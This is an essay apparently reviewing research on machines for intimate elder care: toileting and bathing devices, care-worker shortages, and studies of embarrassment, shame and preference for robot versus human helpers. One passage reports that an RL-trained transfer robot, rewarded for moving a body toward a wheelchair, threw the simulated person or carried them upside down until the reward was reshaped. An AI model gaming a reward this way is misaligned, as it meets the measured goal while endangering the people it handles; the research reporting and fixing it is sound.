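# Shame, dignity and the preference for machine caregivers in elder care

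## Personal care and the machines that take part in it

Personal care is help with looking after one's body, for people who can no longer manage all of it alone. Older people often need it after a stroke or a fall, or because of dementia or frailty. The helper may be a husband, a daughter, a home-care worker or the staff of a care home. Machines now do some of this work. Some older people would rather have a machine than a person wash them or help them on the toilet, and they often say this is because they feel embarrassed or don't want to be a burden.

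Professionals measure how dependent someone is by the activities of daily living: bathing, dressing, toileting, moving from bed to chair, continence and eating. Intimate care is a narrower category, meaning help that exposes or touches the private body. It includes toileting, washing, dressing and changing pads, but not feeding someone or steadying them as they walk.

The term "care robot" is less settled. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *On Healthcare Robots*, surveyed the field for lawmakers and found its definitions scattered and unclear. They distinguish physically assistive robots from socially assistive ones. Yasuhara (2025), in *Current State of Healthcare Robots for Older Adults in Care Facilities*, treats machines for transfer, toileting, bathing and conversation together. Japanese government policy is broader still, promoting "care technology" in nine fields, including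 record-keeping software, according to *ロボット介護機器の社会実装に向けたエビデンス基盤構築のための調査* (2025), a review of the evidence by the consultancy Japan Research Institute (日本総合研究所).

For intimate care, the most useful definition of a care robot is a machine that does part of a carer's task, whether it is a simple automatic device or controlled by AI. Because the term is so broad, someone who tells an interviewer that they would accept a care robot may be thinking of a motorized toilet or a humanoid from a film, and their answer means little unless the interviewer knows which machine they have in mind.

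### One visit to the toilet

*排泄支援ロボット機器の導入運用マニュアル*, a Japanese manual on toileting machines for care homes and families by 松井, 長島 and colleagues, divides a toilet visit into noticing the urge, moving to the toilet, the act itself and clearing up afterwards. Trouble at any of these steps can lead to incontinence. The official Japanese definition of an indoor walking aid lists finer steps inside the toilet room, namely sitting down and getting up, lowering and raising the trousers, wiping, and turning round. A frail person may fall during any of them. Different machines help with different steps, and some steps have no machine.

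| Step | Machine | What a carer may still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing the urge | Bladder sensor; odour sensor (after the event) | Respond to the notice |
| Getting there | Transfer aid or powered walking aid; a bedside toilet shortens the way | Operate the transfer aid |
| Undressing | None; a transfer aid can hold the person upright | Lower the clothes |
| Sitting down | Transfer aid | Guide the person onto the seat |
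| Cleaning | Wash-and-dry seat | Check, and wipe where there is no such seat |
| Dressing | None; a transfer aid can hold the person upright | Raise the clothes |
| Disposing of waste | Bedside toilet that seals or flushes | Remove sealed bags, refill supplies |

DFree, a wearable bladder sensor, tracks how full the bladder is. It sends one notice when urination is likely soon and another when it has probably happened. Helppad detects urine or stool only after the person has passed it, by smell through trousers and pad, and uses the record to build a timetable. A timely notice may be all the help a person needs if they can walk. Otherwise, a carer can come at a better moment, and neither of them has to go through a pad check only to find it dry.

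Transfer aids such as the Hug T1 support a person's weight between bed, wheelchair and toilet. The Hug can also hold someone standing while a carer pulls down their clothes or cleans their skin. Under the official definition, one carer should be able to operate such an aid from start to finish, so the carer stays close to the person throughout. The aid reduces the strain on the carer's back but does little for the person's privacy.

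A wash-and-dry toilet seat sprays warm water from a nozzle and then blows warm air. If the user can sit securely and the water cleans well enough, a caregiver does not have to touch the user's private parts to clean them.

Japanese developers have put much of their effort into the last step, disposing of the waste. An ordinary commode is a chair with a bucket, and somebody has to carry the bucket away. The machines that replace it either flush the waste out through a pipe or seal it in film. The sealing toilet in the manual, a model of the Wrappon brand, weighs about 25 kg and had a catalogue price of 140,800 yen, of which the user paid about 50,800 under long-term-care insurance. A user who can press the button disposes of the waste without help, and a carer can collect several sealed bags at once. Among the effects they expect, 松井 and colleagues put first that the toilet protects self-respect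 by reducing disgust and shame. Case-by-case trials have so far given mixed results on users' quality of life.

How much help a machine can replace depends on what the person can still do. Someone who can stand up, handle their own clothes and press a button may get through a whole night with a sealing toilet and no human help. Someone who cannot will still have a carer undressing them, whatever device they use. In most cases, preferring a machine for toileting means preferring it for one or two of the seven steps.

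### Bathing

Bathing involves undressing, getting into the tub or under the shower, washing, getting out, drying and dressing. Lifts and bath seats help with getting in and out, and other machines spray or wash the body. The official Japanese category covers both kinds, provided the older person can use the device alone or with one carer. The person or the carer does the undressing and dressing, and usually the drying.

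There is less evidence on bathing machines than on toilets. The Japan Research Institute (日本総合研究所) found one health ministry trial of bathing equipment in Japan, held in a private care home. Staff said preparation was quicker and there was less worry about injuries, but the trial produced no measured times.

### How much of this is AI

Most of the machines above contain little or no AI. A sealing toilet has a motor, a roll of film and a button, and its most sophisticated function is stopping when something other than film gets into the sealing unit. A wash-and-dry seat needs a pump, a heater and a fan. A bladder sensor interprets a signal from the body, but it only sends a notice, and a person decides what to do. Machine learning is easier to find in products that monitor a bedroom or suggest how staff might respond to a resident with dementia.

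The simple machines are not common either. According to the count that 日本総合研究所 cites, only 30 per cent of residential facilities had monitoring equipment, the most widespread kind of care technology in Japan. The consultants found two or three urination sensors on the market and almost nothing that predicts or detects a bowel movement. They also rated demand for bedside toilets and transfer aids as low compared with other categories, but they based that rating largely on surveys of care providers. Residents may want a sealing toilet even if their manager sees no need for one, and the market figures would not show this.

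### AI-controlled machines in late 2026

*Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, November 2026) describes the most advanced published demonstration, by Edinburgh, Waseda University in Tokyo and their partners. A humanoid called AIREC lifted a medical mannequin out of bed, carried it to a wheelchair and set it down without human intervention. Earlier humanoids needed a carer for key parts of the same transfer.

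Miller and colleagues trained the control software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements in simulation and receives a numerical reward for good ones. When the program was rewarded mainly for bringing the body closer to the wheelchair, the simulated robot threw the person through the air in some runs and carried them upside down by the ankles in one. To prevent this, the team also rewarded closeness between chosen points on the robot and on the body, withheld the reward for progress whenever the robot lost that closeness, and supplied a rough path for the body to follow. With these changes, the program produced much the same supported carry in every run, after about an hour of training on one graphics card.

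The demonstration on the real robot was more modest. The team replayed movements from the simulation "open-loop", meaning that the robot did not adjust them in response to what it sensed. The mannequin was 155 cm tall and weighed 15 kg, and AIREC's joints limit it to a load of about 35 kg, which is less than almost any adult weighs. APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the demonstration, adds that the team had loosely secured the mannequin's wrists and knees to make it easier to handle. In simulation the software coped with different body sizes and sudden pushes of 300 to 500 newtons, but nobody has yet shown that the physical robot can cope with a frightened person who grabs at its arm.

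A transfer is also only a step toward intimate care. AIREC did not undress, wash or wipe anyone. The project behind it aims to have a robot change a diaper by 2030, which suggests how far off its leaders think the task is. Robotic lifting has a longer history. According to APPSO, RIBA-II, a Japanese robot with a bear's face, demonstrated patient lifting in 2011.

At a contest in a Beijing retirement community in August 2026, a two-armed robot moved an adult from a mock nursing bed to a chair. According to 北京日报's newspaper report *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026), the robot can carry up to 90 kg, but its maker calls it a prototype and had previously tested it only in the laboratory. The report does not cover how much of the movement the robot controlled by itself. A Shenzhen company offers two humanoid series, Tianshu and Tianji, to help with toileting, bathing, dressing and feeding. APPSO reports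 that similar products are on trial in care homes and community centres in several places, but gives no figures on which tasks they perform or how often.

The Japanese care-home operator Charm Care is investing 300 million yen in donut robotics, a start-up that builds humanoids. The two companies have been running experiments since July 2026, and their press release, *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026), presents the humanoids as assistants to staff. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, June 2026) called robots that are both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream", but noted that some developers were getting closer.

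AI-controlled machines for intimate care are still in demonstrations and pilots, and only the simpler devices are in routine use. This could change faster than care homes are used to, since the software for AIREC took so little time to train. Strength, safe contact with a living body, and fine work on skin and clothing will probably take longer to solve. *护工不是人* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary by 脑极体, predicts a long transition rather than a sudden takeover by general-purpose humanoids. It divides care into physical, emotional and cognitive labour, and counts noticing and responding to an old person's fear, loneliness or shame as emotional labour, which even a perfect physical transfer does not include.

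### The shortage of care workers

A shortage of care workers drives much of the public money and interest behind these machines. *第９期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について*, from Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省), adds up prefectural estimates and projects a need for about 2.72 million care workers in fiscal 2040, compared with about 2.15 million in 2022. Most writing on the subject cites this gap of about 570,000, including Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users*, a summary of research on home-care robots. The size of the gap depends on both the projection and the base year. The ministry's previous round, *第８期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について*, gave 690,000, counting from 2019. According to the ministry's head counts, the workforce has since fallen from 2.154 million in 2022 to 2.126 million and then held steady, which widens the current gap to about 590,000. Low pay is one likely reason for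 the decline. ARC WATCHING's *介護事業での人材確保実行策の検討状況* (2025), a research brief, puts monthly pay in care at 303,000 yen including bonuses, 83,000 below the average for all industries, and reports that home-visit services are already shrinking for lack of staff.

The shortage of carers gives managers and ministries their own reasons to welcome the answer "I would rather have the machine", but what should follow from that answer depends on why the older person gave it. One woman likes to deal with her own toilet at night, as she always has. Another prefers the machine because a carer's sighs have made her feel like a nuisance. A third would gladly accept a person if it were the same one each time and that person were not in a hurry. All three may choose the sealing toilet, and giving it to them may be right in each case, but for the second and third it leaves the problem with their human care unresolved.

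## Why a human helper can be harder to accept than a machine

In intimate care, it matters to distinguish embarrassment from shame, and both from humiliation, stigma and the wish not to be a burden, because a machine can relieve one of these without relieving another. In everyday speech, embarrassment and shame mean much the same thing.

### Five reasons and what each predicts

Embarrassment is discomfort at being seen, or imagining being seen, in an exposed or awkward situation. *The influence of robot anthropomorphism on the feelings of embarrassment* (Bartneck, Bleeker and colleagues, 2010) follows the psychologist Rowland Miller, who traced embarrassment to the expectation that other people will think badly of us. The paper cites an earlier study by Harris in which 57 per cent of participants said fear of embarrassment had deterred them from seeking medical care for a complaint they believed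 to be serious. If embarrassment is someone's whole reason for preferring a machine, their embarrassment should fall when no person is present and grow with the number of strangers who come to help.

Shame is a painful judgement that one is a lesser person, and it can persist when nobody is watching. A woman who thinks that an adult who can't clean herself is hardly an adult will still think so when she is alone in the bathroom, and the device beside her bed may remind her of it. Replacing the carer with a machine may therefore not help. Where a machine does ease her shame, it is most likely because she is doing something for herself again. If so, a wash-and-dry seat that she operates should help her more than an equally private machine that runs on the staff's timetable.

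Humiliation is something one person does to another, through contempt or carelessness. Mihailov and Wangmo (2025), in *Does Humanness Matter?*, take examples from earlier writing on care: staff doing other jobs leave residents with dementia on the toilet with the door open, or answer a complaint of discomfort in a condescending tone. A resident treated this way may still think well of herself and simply be angry. A machine holds nobody in contempt, so replacing the offending carer with one should end the humiliation, but so should replacing that carer with a better one. A resident who accepts help from one nurse but asks for the machine when another is on duty does not object to human help in general.

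Nursing home residents can be humiliated without anyone looking at them. Mihailov and Wangmo retell Wachsmuth's story about his 92-year-old aunt, who was confined to bed in a nursing home. "Now they took my dignity," she told him on the phone, because she had to wait for someone to change her diapers. Prompt help from either a machine or a nurse would have resolved her complaint.

Stigma is a social mark that lowers a person's standing. In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman described it as a deeply discrediting attribute, but stressed that an attribute discredits someone only in relation to what others expect. Nobody thinks less of a baby for being incontinent. Goffman also distinguished people whose mark is already known from people who can still hide it and who mainly try to control who finds out. For the second group, a machine can either hide the mark or reveal it. A bladder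 sensor under the clothes may help someone keep incontinence from the neighbours, whereas a toilet beside the bed reveals it to every visitor. Goffman's account therefore predicts that people will choose devices by how visible they are, and may refuse a visible one even if they can use it in private.

Reticence about being a burden means holding back from asking for help to spare the helper's sleep, back and patience. Japanese surveys list it as a separate answer, *ki o tsukau*. A father may feel no embarrassment in front of his daughter and still not want to wake her at three in the morning. This reticence should fall only if the machine spares someone work. A sealing toilet that he can use alone spares his daughter work during the night, but a transfer aid that she must get up to operate does not. Mihailov and Wangmo also take from Wachsmuth the remark "I would not be a burden on a robot."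 That is true, but the user may still be a burden on whoever has to set the robot up and clean it.

In practice people mix these reasons. *Service robots, agency and embarrassing service encounters* (Pitardi, Wirtz and colleagues, 2022) includes an interview with a 60-year-old saleswoman who had needed support to walk after an operation. The nurse struggled to hold her up and sometimes moaned. The woman thought a robot would not complain about her weight. She may have been embarrassed about her body, sorry for the nurse, or hurt by the moaning. A robot might help with all of these, but a second nurse or a hoist would have dealt with at least the last two.

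### Interviews about a robot that cannot wash anyone

Mihailov and Wangmo analysed comments about Pepper, a humanoid robot that talks and gestures, from interviews with 67 people in German-speaking Switzerland: 27 people aged 65 or over, 23 professional caregivers and 17 family caregivers. The interviews lasted 96 minutes on average and covered several technologies.

One older woman said she would rather have a robot bathe her than the various caregivers who did it. She was uncomfortable that so many of them saw her in such a vulnerable state, which is embarrassment in the strict sense. But she was comparing a robot with a succession of caregivers, and might answer differently about one she knew well.

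A family caregiver said that feelings of shame last into advanced dementia, especially for men whom women have to wash. Most care workers are women. The same caregiver described the opposite case, in which a male apprentice arrives to shower a mother-in-law, and called that "not an option". A robot such as Pepper could lather the person's back instead. But the problem is partly the helper's sex. A home with enough staff could send residents who mind a helper of their own sex.

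The only other older participant whose views on personal care Mihailov and Wangmo report disagreed with the woman who wanted a robot to bathe her. This participant would let a robot bring food and tablets but not handle "the personal things". A few participants thought a "nice" robot would be better than an unsympathetic human, or that robot care would be better than none.

Pepper cannot wash anyone, so participants who accepted or refused its help in the shower were imagining a different machine. None of them had experienced how hard it grips or whether it stops when asked. The refusals are as hard to interpret as the acceptances, because many participants disliked Pepper for being cold and having no feelings, and few people would reject a simpler device, such as a toilet seat, for that reason. Mihailov and Wangmo also say that they cannot generalise from their sample, so the interviews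 do not show how common these reasons are. The interviews are still good evidence that the reasons exist, and they provide a starting point for the researchers' argument about the value of human contact.

### Experiments on feeling judged

Much of the experimental work comes from marketing, where the worry is that embarrassed customers stay away. Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, ran five studies, one of which used an actual robot. They showed 98 students either three embarrassing products (a chlamydia self-test, a sex toy and haemorrhoid cream) or three harmless ones, such as hand cream. They asked each student to collect one from either a robot or a human assistant, in separate rooms, where the student would have to name the product. Of the students collecting an embarrassing product, 75 per cent chose the robot, compared with 32 per cent of those collecting a harmless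 one.

To match the robot, the human assistant spoke in a monotone and kept a neutral face, which no good carer would do with someone who was nervous. The result shows that students avoid a blank-faced stranger when they have something to hide, but not whether they would avoid a friendly one.

In an online study, Holthöwer and van Doorn directly measured how judged people felt. They asked 407 people to imagine collecting antibiotics and showed them a photograph of a pharmacy with either the robot Pepper or a human in it. When the antibiotics were for a sexually transmitted disease, participants rated how judged they felt at 4.10 out of 7 with the human and 2.77 with Pepper. When they were for an ear infection, the two ratings were almost the same. For the sexually transmitted disease, the difference in participants' willingness to get the medicine there was much smaller, at 5.48 with the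 robot and 5.15 with the human. For the ear infection, they clearly preferred the human, by 5.94 to 5.24. The robot helped only when there was something to be embarrassed about, which suggests that an older person would want a machine for help with using the toilet but a human for other care.

The remaining comparisons with a human had similar results, but the effects are small. Among 11,815 Facebook users, 1.26 per cent clicked on an advertisement for advice about obesity when it showed a robot, and 0.74 per cent when it showed a human. Other people imagined a restaurant host turning them away because they had forgotten to book. They were slightly more willing to try the owners' other restaurant if the host was a robot than if the host was human.

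Pitardi and colleagues asked 166 people to imagine describing a complaint to a human or robot receptionist at a clinic. For haemorrhoids, participants rated their expected embarrassment at 6.05 out of 7 with a human and 3.97 with a robot. For gastritis, the gap was only 0.7 points.

To find out why, they asked another 121 people to imagine collecting an antifungal treatment for the genitals and to rate the pharmacist's capacity for agency (thinking, planning, exercising self-control and forming opinions) and emotion (such as feeling pleasure or pain). Participants rated the robot low on both, but only its lack of agency statistically accounted for their lower embarrassment. People apparently mind that a human pharmacist can form an opinion of them. If that is right, a carer's kindness cannot remove the embarrassment entirely, because kind people form opinions too. However, the link between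 agency and embarrassment only just reached statistical significance, and participants only imagined the encounter.

None of these studies tests whether shame persists once the human audience has gone. In their preliminary test, Holthöwer and van Doorn asked people how embarrassed, uncomfortable, ashamed and awkward they would feel, and combined the answers into one score. Bartneck and colleagues likewise averaged embarrassment, shame and anxiety. The studies also barely address reluctance to be a burden, since handing over a packet of pills is little trouble for a pharmacist. The experiments support the prediction about embarrassment and leave the other four largely untested.

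### Faces, cameras and remote operators

If embarrassment depends on an audience, some machines should cause more of it than others. Bartneck and colleagues tested this by having 44 students try a "health system", each alone in a locked room. The system asked them to undress so it could weigh them, and then to take their own temperature rectally, which nine did. Some students used a technical box with a voice. Others used iCat, a desktop robot with a cartoon cat's face, which either kept still and gave short commands or moved its face and spoke in full sentences.

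Students behaved more calmly in front of the box, shifting their posture 0.3 times on average, compared with about three times in front of either robot, and making fewer hand movements. Their own ratings of how they had felt differed less: 2.2 out of 7 for the box, 2.8 for the lively robot and 3.2 for the still one. These differences were not statistically significant. The still robot was meant to seem less human than the lively one, so embarrassment did not simply rise with human likeness. People may also gesture less without a face in front of them, whether or not they are embarrassed. The experiment did not include a human nurse for comparison.

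Holthöwer and van Doorn came to a similar conclusion with 703 people and the imaginary pharmacy. Participants buying medicine for a sexually transmitted disease felt more judged by Jia Jia, a robot made to look like a woman, than by a machine-like robot (2.87 against 2.34), and were less willing to get the medicine from Jia Jia. The pictures may not have been a strong test, because participants rated Jia Jia as only slightly more human-like than the other robot. In another experiment, which they summarise briefly, a very human-like robot did no better than a human pharmacist, while a machine-like one did better than both.

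Pitardi and colleagues interviewed 40 people who had recently had an embarrassing experience as customers. Almost all found human staff the most embarrassing. They expected humanoid robots to be easier, mechanical-looking robots easier still, and a text chat easiest of all. Several disliked the robot Pepper's big eyes or the feeling that something was observing them. Voice assistants raised the concern that other people might overhear. This ranking suggests that simple toileting machines, such as a sealing toilet, would be easier to accept because they have no eyes and little speech. A humanoid that changes a diaper would be closer to a nurse, so companies that give their care robots a face may be making them harder to accept.

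A camera can make people feel watched even when no one else is in the room. One of the 40, an engineer aged 27, reasoned that a busy employee soon forgets a customer, but "a robot does not forget". Pitardi and colleagues therefore distinguish privacy during the encounter, which a robot improves, from data privacy, which it may reduce. Data privacy matters more in intimate care. A machine that finds and wipes skin by sight needs a camera pointed at the skin, and people may reasonably want to know what happens to the images. A wash-and-dry seat with a fixed nozzle avoids this problem because it doesn't need a camera.

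*Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors*, by Caine, Šabanović and Carter, is one of the few studies with older participants. The researchers brought 18 people aged 69 to 88 into a research house and had them prepare a surprise party for an imagined caregiver who was monitoring them. Six people had a camera on the wall, six had a stationary robot with a camera on top, and six had a robot that followed them around. Before and afterwards, participants rated how comfortable they would be doing various things at home. With a monitoring device in the house, comfort fell by 3.4 points for sex with a partner, the largest drop, by 1.3 points for taking a shower, and by 0.8 points each for taking a bath and for personal hygiene. It rose for exercising and for dancing around the house.

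Caine and colleagues found that four of the six people with the wall camera took some step to protect their privacy, but only two of the twelve with robots did. They had expected people to protect their privacy more from a robot that visibly follows them. With so few people, the difference could be chance (p = 0.057). It may also mean that people forget that a robot carries a camera. Such a robot would spare them embarrassment without giving them more privacy, because whoever is watching would see just as much of them.

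A machine may also have a person at the other end. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, separated the effect of believing this from the effect of its being true. They recruited 239 adults for a health interview with a virtual human, an animated figure on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled the figure, and others that it was controlled by a person in another room who could see and hear them. Independently of what they were told, some participants got an automatic figure and others got one controlled by a person. The researchers kept 154 people, excluding those who misjudged or disbelieved what they had been told and some whose operator had learned which story they had been given. They also excluded nine sessions in which the software failed.

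Participants who believed they were talking to a computer said they were less reluctant to disclose personal things and tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether an operator was actually there made no difference to either. An experimenter also watched through hidden cameras as Bartneck's students undressed, and triggered everything the box and the robots said, but none of the students noticed the cameras. In an earlier trial run, however, the door had been unlocked, and the thought that someone might come in was enough to make participants reluctant to follow the instructions.

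Korean experiments with robots support the point about belief. Lee, Choi and Kwak had 30 people judge pictures alongside a human, a robot they believed to be autonomous, or the same robot relaying the opinions of a distant expert. Participants felt more strongly that they were dealing with a social being when the robot relayed an expert's opinions than when they believed it was autonomous (4.01 against 3.46, with 5.59 for the human in the room). The relaying robot also had a live human voice, which may explain part of the difference. Choi, Kim and Kwak (2014), in *The autonomy levels and the human intervention levels of robots*, got the same result when robots interviewed 36 people. According to Lee and colleagues, the same research group also found that people felt more embarrassed with a robot interviewer that had a remote human behind it than with an autonomous one.

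If a remote operator can take over a care robot when it gets stuck, users who know this may lose much of the relief of being helped by a machine. Users who don't know will feel at ease because they are mistaken about who can see them. A provider would have a commercial reason to keep quiet about the operator, but honesty requires telling people before they undress.

Machines that converse may also make people feel judged, as human helpers can. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* connects the institute's 2014 research on a virtual interviewer with the success of AI coaching. But that interviewer followed a loose script, while a present-day language model answers freely and can seem to have views of its own. Mihailov and Wangmo cite recent work in which AI agents made people feel heard. A machine that can do that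 may also be able to make people feel judged, if Pitardi and colleagues are right that embarrassment depends on whether the other party seems able to form opinions. Even with older systems, people in some experiments told another person more than they told a robot or a voice assistant. For a machine that washes people, a voice that gives brief warnings about what it will do next is probably safer than one that chats.

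### Who took part

Older people who need intimate care are almost absent from these experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Age | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holthöwer and van Doorn, two rooms | 98 | Mean 21 | Chose a robot or a person to collect a product from |
| Holthöwer and van Doorn, pharmacy | 407 | Mean 27 | Imagined collecting antibiotics |
| Pitardi and colleagues, clinic | 166 | Mean 34 | Imagined talking to a receptionist |
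| Pitardi and colleagues, pharmacy | 121 | Mean 28 | Imagined collecting a treatment |
| Bartneck and colleagues | 44 | 18–22 | Undressed for a box or a robot |
| Gratch and colleagues | 154 | 18–65 | Talked to a figure on a screen |
| Lee and colleagues | 30 | 19–35 | Judged pictures with a robot or a person |
| Caine and colleagues | 18 | 69–88 | Did light tasks in a monitored house |

Caine's was the only study in which all the participants were old, and they all lived independently. None of the machines in these experiments touched anyone. The interviews by Pitardi and colleagues included two retired women, who disagreed. The 82-year-old said a robot would not judge her for what she bought, while the 79-year-old preferred to discuss intimate matters with an employee she could trust not to pass them on.

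Caregivers' views cannot substitute for patients' views. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile, who favoured using robots for logistics and heavy physical work rather than for tasks that call for close personal interaction. Helping a patient into bed may look like heavy physical work to the caregiver but feel much more personal to the patient.

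Results from students could understate or overstate how much older people would prefer a machine. Bartneck and colleagues pointed out that young Dutch people are relaxed about nudity, so older people might feel more embarrassed than the students did and find a machine a greater relief. But Holthöwer and van Doorn studied only first encounters. Someone who has had the same carer wash her every morning for two years may have stopped being embarrassed long ago, and a machine would be less familiar to her than the carer.

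## What older people say they prefer

For years, studies usually found that older people would let a robot clean the bathroom but wanted a person to help them bathe. In *Domestic Robots for Older Adults* (2014), for example, Cory-Ann Smarr and colleagues gave 21 older Americans a checklist of 48 everyday tasks and asked whether a robot or a human should help with each. The participants preferred a robot for chores, moving things around the house and reminders, and a human for personal care. In *Preferences and Expectations for Home Robot Tasks*, a Korean consumer survey, older people were also keener on robots for repetitive housework than for company.

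Smarr's participants could all look after themselves, so when they said that a person should bathe them, they were imagining a need they did not yet have. In later surveys, people who already needed help with bathing gave different answers.

### Preferences in Hong Kong

Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, put Smarr's checklist to 385 people in Hong Kong aged 65 to 99. They grouped participants by how many of the six activities of daily living each could manage alone: all six (independent), three to five (partly dependent), or two or fewer (dependent). Participants rated each task from 1, meaning that only a human should help, to 5, meaning that only a robot should. A score of 3 meant no preference. These are the average scores for personal care:

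| Task | Independent (197 people) | Partly dependent (98) | Dependent (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 1.86 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Dressing | 2.51 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Shaving | 2.31 | 2.86 | 3.11 |
| Washing or combing hair | 2.40 | 2.96 | 2.89 |
| Brushing teeth | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.08 |
| Walking | 2.98 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| Eating | 2.48 | 2.33 | 2.38 |

Independent people clearly wanted a human to help them bathe, while people who needed help leaned towards a robot. Which group a person belonged to accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in answers about bathing, compared with 17 per cent for walking and 7 per cent for dressing. None of the three groups scored near the average bathing score for all 385 people, 2.64, although that average looks like a mild preference for humans and seems to confirm the older finding.

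Partly dependent people, who need help with one or two activities, did not differ significantly on any of these tasks from dependent people, who need help with nearly all activities. The dependent group still preferred a human to entertain them (2.31), to decide which medicines they should take (2.13) and to help them eat.

Lee and colleagues did not ask participants for their reasons. Embarrassment could explain the scores for bathing, but it fits the other tasks less well. Dressing also exposes the body, yet the dependent group had almost no preference about it, and they leaned furthest towards a robot for walking, which does not. The scores would also fit a reluctance to tire the helper, who may have to support the person's weight during walking or bathing but needs more patience than strength for feeding. *Effectiveness of Social Behaviors for Autonomous Wheelchair Robot to Support Elderly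 People* (2015) cites Japanese surveys in which more than 60 per cent of older people viewed robots for physical help favourably, largely because they would hesitate less to ask a robot than a carer. It also cites earlier research in which people hesitated less to give a heavy task to a robot than to a person.

The Hong Kong researchers offer two possible explanations but tested neither. They suspect that some participants preferred the robot because they lacked human help. Many older people in Hong Kong live apart from their children, and many of those with disabilities cannot get the practical help they need. If that is the reason, these participants were comparing the robot with human help that was scarce or missing, and their preference might disappear if human help were available. For the independent group, the researchers suggest that older Chinese people expect their families to look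 after them and might lose face by relying on a robot. The robot would then cause shame, whereas the pharmacy experiments with younger people suggested that robots relieve embarrassment.

The researchers also told participants to imagine a robot that could do each task as well as a human, and showed them no examples. No such robot exists, so the scores are weak evidence of what people think of a bath lift or a wash-and-dry seat. The checklist does not include toileting. The researchers recruited participants in public places, which excluded anyone who could not leave home, and they also excluded people with diagnosed cognitive impairment. They compared the three groups without adjusting for age or sex, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to those factors.

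### Comfort in an American experiment

In *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues (2023) asked 1,273 American adults to imagine that they suddenly needed nursing care and had to move into a home where human carers and robots shared the work. Half read that a human was responsible for their ward, and half that a robot was. Each participant then rated, from 0 to 6, how comfortable they would feel in two scenes, one in which the carer helped them with personal hygiene and one in which the carer brought a glass of water and nudged them to drink it. Participants rated only comfort, and nobody rated both a human and a robot, so the experiment does not show which one any of them would have chosen.

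Participants were less comfortable with the robot overall, at 3.71 compared with 4.39 for the human carer. The researchers had expected a wider gap for intimate care, but it was 0.56 points for personal hygiene and 0.78 for being brought a glass of water. The gap was narrower for hygiene because comfort fell by 0.91 points with the human and 0.69 with the robot. On average, participants still rated their comfort with being washed above the midpoint of the scale for either carer.

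In Holthöwer and van Doorn's imaginary pharmacy, an embarrassing purchase turned a preference for the human into a slight preference for the robot. In this experiment, people still preferred the human, even for washing. Taking a packet from a robot involves no touching, and people may want to be sure of a machine before it handles their bodies. Intimacy may also not be the reason the gap was narrower for washing than for drinking. Both scenes included conversation, and Schönmann and colleagues suggest that talking to a robot may have bothered people more when little else was going on. Being coaxed to drink by a machine could be irritating enough to lower its score for that task.

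The sample included 114 people who said that they needed nursing care. The researchers' simplest regressions give these average comfort scores:

| Scene and respondents | Human carer | Robot carer |
|---|---|---|
| Personal hygiene, not needing care | 3.84 | 3.21 |
| Personal hygiene, needing care | 4.82 | 4.87 |
| Glass of water, not needing care | 4.85 | 3.96 |
| Glass of water, needing care | 4.86 | 4.98 |

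People who needed care were about equally comfortable with a human and a robot, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Needing care was associated with much greater comfort with help with personal hygiene, by 1.66 points when a robot gave it and 0.98 points when a human did. More than half of the increase for the robot is therefore not specific to machines. People who already receive care may have got used to being washed.

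Only 114 respondents needed care, with 57 rating each kind of carer, and 84 of the 114 were men, although men made up 40 per cent of the whole sample. Men and younger people were generally more comfortable with the robot. When Schönmann and colleagues allowed age and sex to affect comfort with a robot differently from comfort with a human, the extra comfort that people needing care felt with the robot fell from 0.68 to 0.46 points for personal hygiene and was no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant for the glass of water. Most of the fall seems to come from age, which suggests that the respondents who needed care were younger than the rest. The whole sample had an average age of 47, while half of Americans who receive care are over 72. An online panel is also a poor place to find the people who need most help, because its members have to be well enough to fill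 in questionnaires.

By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Hoppe and colleagues, participants who rated their own health as "not good" preferred a human to a robot for help with daily living, although participants generally chose the robot, according to Schönmann and colleagues. People in poor health don't necessarily need help to wash, and they may want a carer who would notice if they got worse. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people become more open to machines as they grow frail. The Hong Kong survey is the only one of the three studies in which people who needed help with daily activities tended to prefer a robot, and they did so only for some tasks.

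### Willingness, comfort and preference

Suppose an old man would rather have his regular nurse wash him, would put up with a robot if she were away, and would hate to go unwashed. He tells an interviewer that he would accept a robot, rates his comfort with one at two out of six, and picks the nurse when asked to choose between them. His answers are consistent, but a report could cite them as evidence that older people accept robots, dislike them or prefer humans.

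Whether people say they are willing to accept a robot depends on what they would otherwise face, which interviewers often leave unspecified. Schönmann and colleagues point out that in many surveys, respondents are asked whether they would accept a robot if it let them stay in their own homes. They then weigh a robot at home against a human in a nursing home, and those who say yes may only mean that they do not want to move. Questions about comfort cover how an arrangement would feel, without comparing it to an alternative. To learn whether people prefer a human or a machine, researchers have to offer both for the same task, and even then the answer depends on which human the respondent has in mind.

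Survey results can vary greatly with the question asked. In *Exploring Perceptions toward Home-Care Robots for Older People*, Suwa, Tsujimura and colleagues (2020) cite a 2017 Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, in which 26 per cent of people in Ireland said they would be comfortable with a robot providing services and companionship when they were infirm or elderly. In the researchers' own questionnaire, about two years later, 69 per cent of Irish respondents said they would like to use a home-care robot when receiving care. For Finland, the figures were 25 and 53 per cent. Wording was not the only difference between the surveys, because the Eurobarometer covered the general public. Its mention of companionship may also have put people off. Still, comparing willingness in one country with comfort in another does not show which country likes robots more.

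### Japanese respondents who would rather have human hands

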